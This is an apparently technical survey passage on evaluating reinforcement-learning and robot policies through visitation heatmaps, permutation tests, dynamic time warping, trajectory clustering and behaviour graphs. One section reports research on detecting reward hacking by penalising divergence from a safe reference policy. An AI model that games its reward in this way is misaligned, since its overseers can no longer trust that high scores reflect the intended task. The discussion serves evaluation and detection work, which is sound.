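One map shows the share of time the robot spent in each cell. Another shows the share of episodes in which the robot entered the cell at all, and the two may look different. If a robot waits at its charging dock for half of every episode, the dock takes up half of the first map's total and the rest of the house looks faint. In the second map, the dock is no brighter than any other cell the robot visits in every episode. The second map is often more useful for finding side effects, because a robot can break a vase by hitting it once.

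To compare two policies, the evaluator subtracts one map from the other, cell by cell. In the earlier example of two routes to a table, subtracting policy 2's map from policy 1's gives +0.05 in the six cells that only route A crosses, −0.05 in the six that only route B crosses, and 0 in the shared cells. The difference map shows where the policies differ, which their total variation distance of 0.3 does not.

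Cells have arbitrary edges, so some researchers prefer a smooth density. Kernel density estimation puts a small hill of probability on every recorded position and adds the hills together. *Improving Online Reinforcement Learning via Bidirectional Behavior Prior Distillation* (2026) does this for an agent moving around a square with eight patches of reward, and draws the map at five points in training to compare how two training methods explore. The width of the hills matters as much as the size of the cells. If the hills are 30 centimetres wide, a robot that drives close to a wall will seem to spend some of its time on the other side.

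### Two ways down a cave

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) provides heatmaps with a set of safety tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom. The agents see only first-person images. In one task, an agent must reach the bottom of a cave. It earns 0.05 points for each unit of depth, and its cost is the health it loses in falls. A drop of up to 96 units does no harm, and each further unit takes away 0.1 points of health. In the easiest version, a winding staircase leads down in steps of 24 units, so an agent can descend without damage.

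The maps compare two agents. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard training method that ignores the cost, while PPOPID is a variant that keeps adjusting a penalty to hold the cost below a limit. On a plan of the cave, the PPO agent goes straight over the edge and the PPOPID agent follows the winding path. Their scores were as follows:

| Agent | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 243.42 | 475.62 |
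| PPOPID | 231.53 | 43.91 |

The rewards differ by only 5%, so an evaluator who looked only at them would have missed the leap. The costs differ by a factor of eleven and show that one agent was falling hard. Anyone who knew the rules could have worked out the leap from the table. PPO's reward corresponds to a depth of about 4,870 units, and a single fall from that height would incur a cost of (4,870 − 96) × 0.1, or about 477, which is almost exactly PPO's cost. The staircase is harmless, so with a cost of 44, PPOPID must still have been dropping off it somewhere. Its map doesn't show these drops because it has no heights on it.

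The maps also come from 100 million steps into training, while the scores come from 500 million. Each map pools the latest 1,000 episodes of an agent that was still learning, so it may blur together changes in the agent's behavior. The blurring is probably slight, because those episodes make up at most about 2% of the training up to that point.

Other maps in the benchmark add more information to the scores. In a task about collecting items from a floor partly covered in lava, the costs show that PPO spent about 173 steps per episode on lava and PPOPID about 51. Only the maps show that PPO kept circling the whole area while PPOPID mostly crossed the middle. In another task, where agents shoot explosive barrels and must avoid harming bystanders, the PPOPID agent favoured the centre of the map early in training and the bottom-right corner by the end. Neither the reward nor the cost depends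 directly on where the agent stands, so the scores could not have revealed this pattern. Tomilin and colleagues note that many policies with distinct behaviour could have the same reward and cost. They compare the maps qualitatively and don't calculate distances between maps.

*Generic Guard AI in Stealth Game with Composite Potential Fields* (Xu and Verbrugge, 2025) comes closer to a case where the scores agree but the maps differ. It compares ways of controlling the guards that patrol a building in a stealth game. Under one method, guards head for whichever place has gone longest without a visit. The paper's own method also considers clues about the player's position and the layout of the building. On grid maps, both methods covered 94% of the area in a minute. But in a heatmap of one level, the first method's guards made nearly all their visits in a few main corridors, presumably because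 they had to pass through them to reach the neglected corners. The second method's guards spread their visits more evenly. The coverage figure can't distinguish these patterns because it counts a cell as covered after one visit. Guards did double back more often under the first method, 9.14 times per run compared with 2.94, which hints at the difference. Both of these figures are averages over five levels, so they don't describe quite the same patrols as the heatmap.

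### Near-identical actions, different places

Mapping the states an agent visits takes more work than comparing actions, but it can reveal differences that comparing actions misses. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) show this with a small grid world in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*. Two policies choose almost the same actions throughout the grid, but one goes through a doorway and the other never reaches the far side. A comparison of actions rates them as very similar, whereas maps built from 10,000 episodes of each are clearly different. One choice in one cell causes this difference, unlike on the staircase landing described earlier, where small differences in action added up over many steps. For a real robot, that choice might come at an actual doorway or at the critical moment in grasping an object.

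Comparing actions can also exaggerate a difference. In another of their grids, the two policies disagree only in cells that neither can reach, so they behave identically, but comparing their actions makes them look far apart. *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (2022) describes some methods that represent a policy by its action probabilities in a few key states. These methods would miss the doorway unless somebody had picked it as a key state.

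The difficulty with states is that there may be too many of them to count. A two-legged walking robot in one of their simulations has 24 state variables, and ten bins for each would make $10^{24}$ cells. Kanervisto and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from speaker recognition. They pool the recorded states of all the policies and fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the pool as a set of overlapping clouds, each with a centre $\mu_k$, a spread and a weight. They mostly used 64 clouds. Each policy then gets its own copy of the mixture, in which they shift the centres towards that policy's states. If about $n_k$ of the policy's readings belong to cloud $k$ and their average position is $m_k$, the new centre is

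$$\hat\mu_k = \alpha_k m_k + (1-\alpha_k)\mu_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{n_k+16}.$$

The centre of a cloud doesn't move if the policy has no readings there, moves halfway to the policy's own average with 16 readings, and moves 90% of the way with 144, so a few stray readings can't distort the result. The distance between two policies is half the weighted sum of the squared gaps between their centres, with each gap measured relative to the spread of its cloud. This distance is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two adapted mixtures.

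The formula can miss differences in how often robots do something. Suppose a flat has two rooms, each covered by one cloud, and two robots use the same spots within each room. One spends 90% of its time in the kitchen, and the other spends 90% in the bedroom. Their average positions within each room are the same, so the centres coincide and the distance is zero. This may matter less in speech, because speakers of a language use much the same sounds but pronounce them differently. Kanervisto and colleagues mention that one could also adapt the clouds' weights, which would account for frequency, but they kept the weights fixed because their distance formula requires it.

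They tested the method on five simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. They trained a policy three times on each task, saved 100 versions from each run, and measured the distances between versions. To judge expressiveness, meaning how well a method separates policies that differ, they checked whether its distances correlated with differences in average return. To judge sampling noise, they repeated the measurement with 10 to 100 episodes per policy and measured how much the distances changed.

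A single Gaussian per policy separated the policies but needed many episodes before its distances stabilised, as did a neural network trained to recognise each policy's states. The mixture of 64 Gaussians was more stable with few episodes, though in some tasks one to four Gaussians gave the most stable results. Counting states in ten bins per variable did well on both tests except with the walking robot, where it ran out of memory on a machine with 64 gigabytes. A floor plan has only two coordinates, so there seems to be little reason to use anything more elaborate than counting for it.

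Neither test is ideal. Mapping states is meant to find differences that don't show up in the return, so agreement with the return is a strange measure of success. Kanervisto and colleagues acknowledge that returns are limited in what they can express, and they chose tasks in which the reward depends closely on the states. In their test of noise, they treat each method's result from 100 episodes as correct, so the test can't detect errors that remain at 100 episodes.

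Kanervisto and colleagues had found their method impractical for training because it needs fresh episodes after every change to the policy, but later work has taken up the idea for that purpose. In *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026) compress the networks of many policies into a few numbers from which a decoder can rebuild them. An earlier version of the method required the rebuilt policies to choose the same actions as the originals, and it failed on harder tasks such as a one-legged hopping robot. The new version instead requires the rebuilt policies, taken together, to visit the same states as the originals. To choose which policies to compress, Fraschini and colleagues fit a separate mixture to each policy's states, which preserves the frequencies lost with the shifted centres. They also found that selecting policies for unusual actions often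 discarded rare policies that performed well.

### Comparing agents with people

A human player can serve as the reference policy for a map. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, recorded 2.1 billion time steps of agents playing three Atari games and Minecraft. They treated the screen image as the state. To make the images countable, they shrank each one to 8 by 8 grey pixels and rounded every pixel to one of four brightness levels, which keeps objects such as the ball and the player's figure visible. This still allows about $3 \times 10^{38}$ different images, but an agent encounters only a tiny fraction of them.

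Their measure of human similarity is the number of distinct images that both the agent and the human players encountered, divided by the number that either encountered. They then correlated both this measure and the task reward with three measures that need neither a task nor a human player. Input entropy is higher when an agent spreads its visits widely and evenly over the images. Information gain estimates how much the agent could have learned about which image follows which. Empowerment estimates how strongly the agent's actions influence the next image.

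| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

In the submarine game Seaquest, the PPO agent scored about five times as much per step as an agent that pressed buttons at random, but it overlapped with the human players only half as much as the random agent did (0.0015 against 0.0031). A high score therefore seems to be poor evidence that an agent plays the way people do.

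The correlations deserve some caution. They rest on 26 pairings of an agent with a game, and four of those involve an agent that never presses a button. That agent comes last on every measure, which raises all the correlations. The overlap is also a crude measure, since it gives an image that appeared once the same weight as one that appeared a million times. The human recordings contain about 250,000 frames per Atari game, against 100 million for each agent, and the largest overlap in any game was 3.5%. An agent that did everything the people did and then kept exploring would lower its overlap. Matusch and colleagues point out that the human data are limited and that they don't know what instructions the players had.

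They also call their way of shrinking the images naive. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest input entropy, probably because swinging the camera produces many different images. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, dealt with this problem when they compared adults, children and agents in Crafter, a similar but simpler game. Crafter generates a new landscape for every episode, so locations don't correspond between episodes. The researchers described the state by what the player was facing, what the player was carrying, and any improvement in health, food, water or energy. They left out moves from place to place, so two players who walk to the same kind of tree by different routes look identical.

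With this description, people who achieved more in the game had higher input entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most of those actions do nothing. These findings are compatible with the earlier result because Lidayan and colleagues correlated the measures with people's success at exploring, while Matusch and colleagues correlated them with an agent's resemblance to people.

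### How far apart two identical policies look

Maps from small samples differ even when the policies don't. Suppose two identical policies spend their time evenly over $K$ cells, and the evaluator takes $n$ independent readings from each. In any one cell, each estimated share has a variance of about $1/(Kn)$, so the difference between the two has a variance of about $2/(Kn)$. The average size of a normally distributed quantity with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, which here comes to $2/\sqrt{\pi K n}$. Adding this up over $K$ cells and halving it gives the average total variation distance:

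$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\text{TV}}\big] \approx \sqrt{\frac{K}{\pi n}}.$$

With 100 cells and 1,000 readings from each policy, that is 0.18, although the true distance is zero. This is more than half the distance of 0.3 between the policies in the two-route example. Smaller cells make the problem worse, as the table shows for a room four metres square:

| Cell width | Number of cells | Average distance, 1,000 readings each | Average distance, 10,000 readings each |
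|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | 25 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 40 cm | 100 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 20 cm | 400 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 4 cm | 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

The values come from Poisson counts and differ noticeably from the formula only in the bottom row, where most cells hold at most one reading. An evaluator who used four-centimetre cells to get a very detailed map could compare a policy with itself and conclude that there was almost no similarity.

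Real readings are also not independent, because a robot that is beside the sofa now will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. So 1,000 consecutive readings may carry no more information than 100 independent ones. With 100 cells, the average distance between identical policies would then be 0.52 instead of 0.18.

Logging faster doesn't help with this. Suppose the robot in the two-route example takes each route half the time, and the evaluator records 100 readings in every cell the robot crosses. Twenty episodes yield 20,000 readings. If these were independent, two batches from the same policy would differ by only about 0.015 on average. But the robot chooses its route once per episode, so each batch contains only 20 choices. One batch might have 12 trips by route A and the other 9. The average distance between batches is therefore about 0.075, five times as large, and only more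 episodes would reduce it.

### Shuffling whole episodes

A permutation test can check whether a measured distance is larger than this noise. Suppose the evaluator has 20 episodes from each of two policies and has measured the distance between their maps. The evaluator pools all 40 episodes, splits them at random into two groups of 20, draws a map for each group, and measures the distance again. Repeating this 9,999 times shows what distances arise when the grouping is unrelated to policy. If only 100 of these distances are at least as large as the original one, the p-value is (100 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or about 0.01.

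The shuffled maps contain as many episodes as the real ones and use the same cells, so they have the same upward bias, and the evaluator doesn't need a formula to correct for it. *AdaStop* (2023), which uses permutation tests to compare the scores of trained agents, notes that these tests keep the false-alarm rate at the chosen level for any fixed sample size and work well on very small samples. However, the number of episodes limits how low the p-value can go. Six episodes, three from each policy, can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, and swapping the two groups leaves the distance unchanged, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. With four from each policy, it can reach 0.03.

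The evaluator needs to shuffle whole episodes, not single readings. Shuffling single readings in the two-route example would give each group nearly the same mix of both routes, and the shuffled distances would be around 0.015. The typical distance between two batches from the same policy, 0.075, would then look like strong evidence of a difference.

Episodes also have to be interchangeable if the policies are the same, and they aren't if a policy is still learning while the evaluator records it. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines permutation tests on records of several agents learning together. Within each of two games, the share of significant results varied more than tenfold even though the number of rounds stayed the same. The evaluator should therefore freeze both policies before recording, and alternate between them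 so that a change in the lighting or a worn gripper affects both equally.

A significant distance doesn't show which cells are responsible. Testing 100 cells separately at the 5% level would flag about five of them by chance. It is better to record the largest cell difference in each shuffled map and flag a cell in the real data only if its difference exceeds 95% of those maxima.

Even a well-established difference between two policies' maps may be an improvement, because learning to do a task properly can change an agent's behaviour as much as learning to cheat. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising departures from a reference policy's occupancy prevented reward hacking in their simulations, but *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports less success in four small grid worlds. It compares a safe policy with a hacking one and with a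 good one trained on the true reward. The designers observe returns of $J_{\text{safe}}$, $J_{\text{hack}}$ and $J_{\text{good}}$ for these policies, and the last two diverge from the safe policy by $D_{\text{hack}}$ and $D_{\text{good}}$. They subtract $\lambda D$ from each return and want the good policy to score highest. It beats the safe policy only if $\lambda$ is below $(J_{\text{good}} - J_{\text{safe}})/D_{\text{good}}$. When the hack has a higher observed return than the good policy and is also farther from the safe one, the good policy beats it only if $\lambda$ is above $(J_{\text{hack}} - J_{\text{good}})/(D_{\text{hack}} - D_{\text{good}})$. When the hack has a higher observed return but is no farther away, no $\lambda$ works. Maps from 1,000 episodes of each policy showed that in many cases no suitable $\lambda$ existed.

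### What a map leaves out

A map of positions doesn't record the order of visits. It also doesn't distinguish frequent visits from slow ones. A robot that crosses a cell ten times at one metre per second leaves as many readings as one that crosses it once at a tenth of that speed, though a person standing there would find the two very different. If the log has only one reading per second, it misses more than half of the 40-centimetre cells on the fast robot's path.

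A map of positions also omits contact and force. The robot's base may follow the same line in two episodes while its elbow misses a shelf in one and hits it in the other. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, recall an experiment in which a controller that could only switch its motors fully on or fully off matched the scores of conventional controllers on standard simulated tasks. On a real machine, such a controller could cause damage. If it followed the same paths as a gentler one, a map of positions would not show the problem, but a record of the motor commands would. One remedy is to map events as well as positions. Xu and Verbrugge drew a second heatmap of the places where guards attacked the player, and an evaluator could do the same for a robot's collisions.

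Rare events appear on the map, but readers will probably miss them. If a robot cuts across a flower bed in one episode out of 100, and spends one of that episode's 50 steps there, the flower bed's share of the time is 0.0002. This looks like zero on an ordinary colour scale and adds almost nothing to the total variation distance. Mapping the share of episodes that enter each cell raises the figure to 0.01, and marking every cell that the reference policy never entered would make the flower bed stand out.

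Finally, a map can use the wrong coordinates. In one HASARD task, the agent has to collect health items and avoid harmful ones, and the game scatters both at random in every episode. Heatmaps show the PPOPID agent wandering and bumping into walls at first, then hardly moving, and finally covering the floor with confidence. Because the items move between episodes, the heatmaps can't show whether the agent steers around the harmful ones. The cost figures do show avoidance, with the agent picking up about 5 harmful items per episode, against 52 for plain PPO. A map of the agent's position relative to the nearest harmful item would also show how far the agent stays from those items, if the log records where they were.

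## Grouping trajectories into kinds of behaviour

A visitation map adds up where a robot went over many episodes, but it doesn't show how many different ways the robot does its task. An evaluator can find these ways by comparing whole trajectories and grouping similar ones. Each group is a behaviour mode, such as going round the sofa or squeezing between the chairs, and its share of the episodes is how often the robot acts that way. An unintended strategy might form a small group of its own, and an evaluator could then watch a few videos from that group instead of every episode.

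The evaluator has to choose a behaviour descriptor (the features that represent an episode), a distance between descriptors, a clustering method and a number of groups, and the right choices depend on the purpose. For example, lifting a cup by the handle and lifting it by the rim count as the same behaviour if the descriptor contains only the position of the robot's base, but almost every episode counts as a different behaviour if it contains every joint angle to a tenth of a degree.

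### Dynamic time warping by hand

Suppose a robot drives three metres down a corridor, and its logged positions are 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres. On another day it pauses on the way, and its logged positions are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3. To compare the two logs reading by reading, the evaluator has to pad the shorter one to 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3. The gaps between the logged positions are then 0, 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 metres, which add up to 4 metres, although the robot followed the same path both times.

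Dynamic time warping (DTW), a method with a long history in speech processing, removes this effect by letting one reading match several. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, adapted it to the paths of navigation agents. The matching must begin with the opening readings of both logs, end with their final readings, and never go backwards in either. Among all such matchings, DTW finds the one with the smallest total distance. If $c(i,j)$ is the distance between reading $i$ of one log and reading $j$ of the other, the smallest total up to that pair is

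$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

One can fill in the totals by hand, starting at the top left. Each entry is the distance between its two readings plus the smallest neighbouring entry above, to the left, or diagonally above and to the left:

| Direct run ↓, run with a pause → | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
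| **2** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom-right entry is the DTW distance, which is 0 because the direct run's single reading at 1 metre matches all three readings of the pause.

On a third day the robot makes a detour. It drives to (1, 0), moves a metre sideways to (1, 1), continues to (2, 1), returns to (2, 0) and finishes at (3, 0). The two readings off the line are each at least a metre from every point of the direct run, and each must be matched to one of those points, so the distance is at least 2. Matching the remaining readings to points at the same positions gives exactly 2. Comparing the runs reading by reading would have given about 3.8 for the detour and 4 for the pause, making the pause the bigger departure.

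Evaluators sometimes need to count pauses. If a robot stops in a doorway while someone waits behind it, the pause is the problem, but DTW gives it a distance of zero. *The Induced Matching Distance* (2025) notes that DTW is not a true metric, because it can give different trajectories a distance of zero and because the triangle inequality can fail. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes a common constraint, which is to match only readings that are at most $w$ steps apart. With the padded log, the pause adds 4 to the distance when $w = 0$, 2 when $w = 1$, and nothing when $w$ is 2 or more. It may be simpler to record the duration separately.

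Pauses away from the shared route increase the distance between trajectories. If the robot waits at (1, 1) for ten more readings, its distance from the direct run rises from 2 to 12. Dividing by the number of matched pairs reduces this effect, giving distances of 0.33 and 0.75.

DTW keeps the order of events, which maps of positions lose. *REACT* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2024) uses a distance that ignores order. It is the average distance from each point on each path to the nearest point on the other path. A robot that drives the corridor from 3 to 0 is therefore at distance zero from one that drives it from 0 to 3, while the DTW distance between them is 8.

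Ilharco and colleagues convert DTW into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{nDTW} = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{DTW}(R,Q)}{|R|\, d_{\text{th}}}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the reference path, $|R|$ is its number of readings, $Q$ is the agent's path, and $d_{\text{th}}$ is how close to the goal the agent must stop to succeed. With a threshold of 3 metres, the detour scores 0.85 and the pause scores 1. The score is still used, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* lists it along with a version that scores failed episodes as zero.

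To test nDTW, nine people ranked sets of five random paths by which they would prefer a robot to take if they told it to follow a given reference path. nDTW agreed with the rankings better than path length did in 242 sets and worse in 17. The closest comparison was with a score that combines coverage of the reference path with length. nDTW agreed better in 162 sets and worse in 46. The paths were on an empty grid, so the rankings reflect the shape of a route and not what a robot might have hit.

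### Which features, in which units

DTW can compare any two sequences if there is a way to measure the distance between their readings, and much of the result depends on the distance chosen. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) compares robot gripper movements using position in metres, rotation in radians and the raw gripper reading, each with a weight of one. A metre of travel therefore counts as much as 57 degrees of rotation. On a tabletop, where a gripper may move 30 centimetres and turn through 90 degrees, rotation would dominate the distance.

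*SAFECAST* (2026) uses DTW to discard near-duplicate rollouts from a training set. It records only the position of the robot's hand, subtracts the starting position, and rejects a rollout whose average distance from an earlier one is below 0.02. This is reasonable for removing near-duplicates, but it treats two reaches with the same shape as identical even if one starts 20 centimetres farther left and hits a wine glass. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) compares agents with people using one DTW distance for states and another for actions, which at least separates differences in state from differences in action.

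With a trajectory embedding, the evaluator doesn't have to choose weights by hand. A neural network turns the whole trajectory into a short list of numbers, and the evaluator measures distances between lists. In *On Learning Informative Trajectory Embeddings for Imitation, Classification and Regression* (2025), the list has ten numbers, and changing one of them visibly changes how a simulated walker moves. Wasserstein distances between sets of ten of these embeddings separated policies of different ability.

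Training the network still determines how much a metre counts relative to a radian, but nobody can see that weighting directly. In the corridor, a DTW distance of 2 means that two readings were each a metre off the line, whereas a distance of 2 between embeddings has no such physical meaning. An embedding that separates skilled walkers from clumsy ones may still place careful and careless robots close together.

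### Behavior Graphs

*Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) groups short stretches of an episode and then rejoins them in order. The method needs a trained policy, recordings of its rollouts, and a success or failure label for each one.

They record the output of the policy's own encoder, the part of its network that turns observations into a list of numbers, at every time step. Because single steps are noisy, they average these outputs over a sliding window. They then reduce each average to fewer dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together. Next, they pool the resulting points from all episodes and group them with k-means, which places $k$ centres, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle.

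Every window now has a group label, and consecutive windows with the same label merge into one segment. An episode whose windows read "reach, reach, grasp, grasp, grasp, carry" becomes "reach, grasp, carry". As with DTW, a long hesitation in the middle of a grasp is lost at this step.

The groups become the nodes of a graph, together with a start node and two end nodes for success and failure. Each arrow's weight is the share of departures from one node that led to the next. If the robot leaves "reach" 50 times and goes to "grasp" 40 of those times, the arrow from "reach" to "grasp" has a weight of 0.8.

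Each node also has a success likelihood, which is the share of episodes visiting it that succeeded. If 20 episodes include a second attempt at grasping and 8 of them succeed, that node's success likelihood is 0.4. Nodes with more visits are larger, and each node's colour runs from red for failure to green for success. A vision-language model writes a caption for each node from a sheet of still images, then revises all the captions together. Clicking on a node or an arrow opens the corresponding videos.

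The colours can hide side effects. If the robot shoves a glass aside in a tenth of its episodes but still delivers the cup every time, the node for the shove is bright green. An evaluator could add a third end node for successful episodes that disturbed something, provided someone has labelled those episodes.

Multiplying the arrows' weights along a path gives the path's probability only if the next behaviour depends on the current one and not on anything earlier (the Markov assumption). This assumption fails for the earlier robot, whose turn at the second fork always matches its turn at the first. If the robot crosses the same stretch of hall between the forks every time, the graph has one node for the hall, with a weight of 0.5 on each arrow leaving it. The graph therefore gives a probability of 0.25 to the path from the left corridor through the hall to the right corridor, although the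 robot never takes it. With the wet paint and the carpet in place, the graph would wrongly predict damage.

Bauer and colleagues offer a prefix tree as an alternative. Each node stands for everything the robot has done so far, so "left, then hall" and "right, then hall" are different nodes, and the false route disappears. The tree grows with the number of different orders in which the robot does things, and by default they hide branches that fewer than 2% of episodes follow. With 60 episodes, one episode is 1.7%, so the default hides any branch that only one episode follows.

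### Less effort, similar decisions

Eighteen people used the graphs to analyse a real robot arm on three tasks, with 60 rollouts each: setting a table, preparing a tray, and putting vegetables in a pot. For the first two tasks, participants saw either a graph or a video browser that showed six rollouts at a time and could filter them by outcome. They then chose which extra demonstrations the robot should learn from, such as ones with the milk carton on the left. For the third task, they could choose either display, and 16 of the 18 chose the graph.

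The experimenters had already collected 30 demonstrations for every option, retrained the policy on each set, and measured the result over 60 rollouts. This let them score a decision by its regret, the gap in success rate between the best option and the chosen one. The table gives the estimated effect of using the graph instead of the videos, after adjusting for task, order and experience.

| Measure | Graph minus videos | 95% credible interval |
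|---|---|---|
| Perceived time pressure (0–100) | −26.1 | −38.4 to −14.0 |
| Perceived effort (0–100) | −22.9 | −37.7 to −7.8 |
| Confidence (0–100) | +2.5 | −9.8 to +15.5 |
| Regret (percentage points) | +0.9 | −6.1 to +8.5 |

People found the graph easier to work with, which helps if it leads them to look at more of the data, but their decisions were no better. Bauer and colleagues take the similar regret as a sign that the graph loses little information, but the interval includes decisions up to 8.5 points worse or 6.1 points better. The cooking task was unlikely to show a difference between the displays, because none of its options made a significant difference to the robot. The reported savings are also based on people's ratings of how the work felt, not on measured time.

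With 60 rollouts, a patient person can watch the videos, as Bauer and colleagues more or less concede. The graph should help more with thousands of rollouts. But the participants were looking for common failures, while someone auditing a robot for side effects is looking for rare events in successful rollouts. An interpretable display might even make those events harder to find if it leads people to stop looking too early. A more direct test would be to hide a few successful rollouts that caused damage among several hundred others and count how many of the damaging ones people find with each display.

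### Letting people do the grouping

A person can sort trajectories without computing a distance between them. *ESI-BENCH* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests multimodal language models that explore simulated rooms to answer questions about them. Asked whether a chestnut was inside a glass, the models checked in four ways: they moved behind the glass, looked down from above, picked the chestnut up, or poured it out. The benchmark scores only the answer, so all four count the same, even though the last two disturb the scene.

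To see how common such variety was, annotators grouped successful explorations in seven kinds of question by their overall pattern, without a list of strategies to choose from.

| Kind of question | Groups found |
|---|---|
| Objects seen through transparent material | 6 |
| Partly hidden objects | 4 |
| Whether objects touch | 4 |
| Which object is larger | 4 |
| Fitting objects into containers | 3 |
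| Which container holds more liquid | 3 |
| Which object is nearer | 3 |

Annotators can recognise "pours it out to look" as a strategy even if it takes a different path every time, which would be hard to do by measuring the distance between positions. They can also notice that pouring is odd. The counts are harder to use because Hong and colleagues give the number of groups without saying how many explorations fell into each, so a strategy that appeared once counts as much as one that appeared in most of them. They also don't report how well the annotators agreed, and one annotator might split into three strategies what another calls "moves to a better view". Sorting by hand also quickly becomes a lot of work. A sensible compromise is to have people group a random sample, then check whether an automatic method reproduces their groups.

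### Do the groups survive a second look?

k-means returns $k$ groups even from a featureless cloud of points, so the existence of groups is not evidence that the robot has distinct ways of acting. The embedding can also change the answer. Bauer and colleagues checked how well the boundaries between segments matched the moments when the gripper opened or closed in their three tasks. The table gives the F1 score, which would be 1 for a perfect match. It compares the policy's encoder with the robot's own joint readings and with DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. PCA is a simpler way of reducing dimensions than UMAP.

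| Embedding | No reduction | PCA | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's encoder | 0.264 | 0.254 | 0.160 |
| Joint readings | 0.093 | 0.120 | 0.182 |
| DINOv3 | 0.088 | 0.082 | 0.169 |

The policy's encoder did best on average but worst with UMAP, the default in the rest of the experiments. The gaps with UMAP are small and come from only three datasets. The researchers prefer UMAP because its graphs are easier to read. All nine scores are low, perhaps partly because gripper movements are a rough guide to where a behaviour ends. For example, a robot can slide a tray without grasping anything.

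The number of groups matters as well. Bauer and colleagues leave it largely to the user, as a matter of how much detail they want. Khanal, A V and Rana (2026), in *DISEIL*, choose it automatically when they group a simulated robot's failures to decide which demonstration to request next. They use the silhouette score, which for each point is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ is the average distance to the nearest other group. Fixing the number instead lowered the robot's final success rate by between 4.1 and 7.4 percentage points on average, and the best fixed number was two, three or five depending on the task.

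Another rule is to choose the number of groups that makes the next group easiest to predict from the current one. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) apply it to a simulated running cheetah in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* and get ten groups. They have to start the search at two, because a single group would make the next one perfectly predictable.

Neither rule can find a distinction that the descriptor leaves out. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, Khanal and colleagues found that a descriptor with only position grouped two different failures together. In one, the block was in the right place at the wrong angle, and in the other, the angle was right but the robot had lost contact. Adding orientation separated them. Even knowing the true number of modes may not be enough to find them all. In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning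 Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026), a method with four codes for four known modes still missed some because it sometimes treated small variations in state as separate modes.

An evaluator can check how stable the groups are by clustering again with resampled episodes, different starting centres, neighbouring values of $k$, or another embedding. The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings by counting the pairs of episodes that both put together or both keep apart. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. If a group's episodes scatter into other groups whenever $k$ goes from six to seven, the group's share of the episodes doesn't mean much.

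### Rare behaviours

Stable groups can still hide rare behaviours, because k-means minimises the total squared distance from points to their centres. Suppose one measured feature varies normally over 99% of episodes, and in the other 1% the robot does something else. With two groups, k-means can either isolate the odd episodes or split the common ones in half. Splitting reduces the common episodes' total squared distance by a fraction $2/\pi$, or about 64%. This outweighs the squared distance added by grouping the odd episodes with common ones, unless the odd episodes lie more than about nine standard deviations from the common average. If they make up only 0.1% of episodes, the threshold is about 26 standard deviations, and a robot that clips a vase once in a thousand trips will seldom move that differently from usual.

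An evaluator can measure this weakness on rollouts whose groups are already known. In a navigation task in *MOSS* (2026), a policy reached its goal in 939 of 1,000 rollouts, taking four different routes 188, 242, 267 and 242 times. An evaluator could hide the route labels and see whether clustering recovers them. All four routes are common, so a harder test is to delete 180 of the 188 rollouts on the rarest route, which leaves it with about 1% of the total, and cluster again. It also helps to look separately at the episodes farthest from any cluster centre, whichever group they were assigned to. Clustering cannot find behaviour that never occurred in the recordings, so Altmann and colleagues search for starting positions from which the policy produces trajectories unlike one another.

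### Captions, and what the encoder leaves out

People tend to believe a group's name once it has one. Khanal and colleagues use a language model to label the cause of each failure, then name each group after the most common cause among its members. In one logged round of a wiping task, two of the three failures shown for a group were labelled "contact instability" and the third "pose mismatch", but the group had a single name. Across three settings, 84% to 91% of a group's members shared its main label. As Khanal and colleagues point out, this measures agreement with the model's own labels, so a consistent mistake by the model would raise the figure. They compute the geometry separately because vision-language models are unreliable at judging distances and positions from images. A caption based on a few still frames could also miss contact that happened between frames, such as an elbow touching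 a glass.

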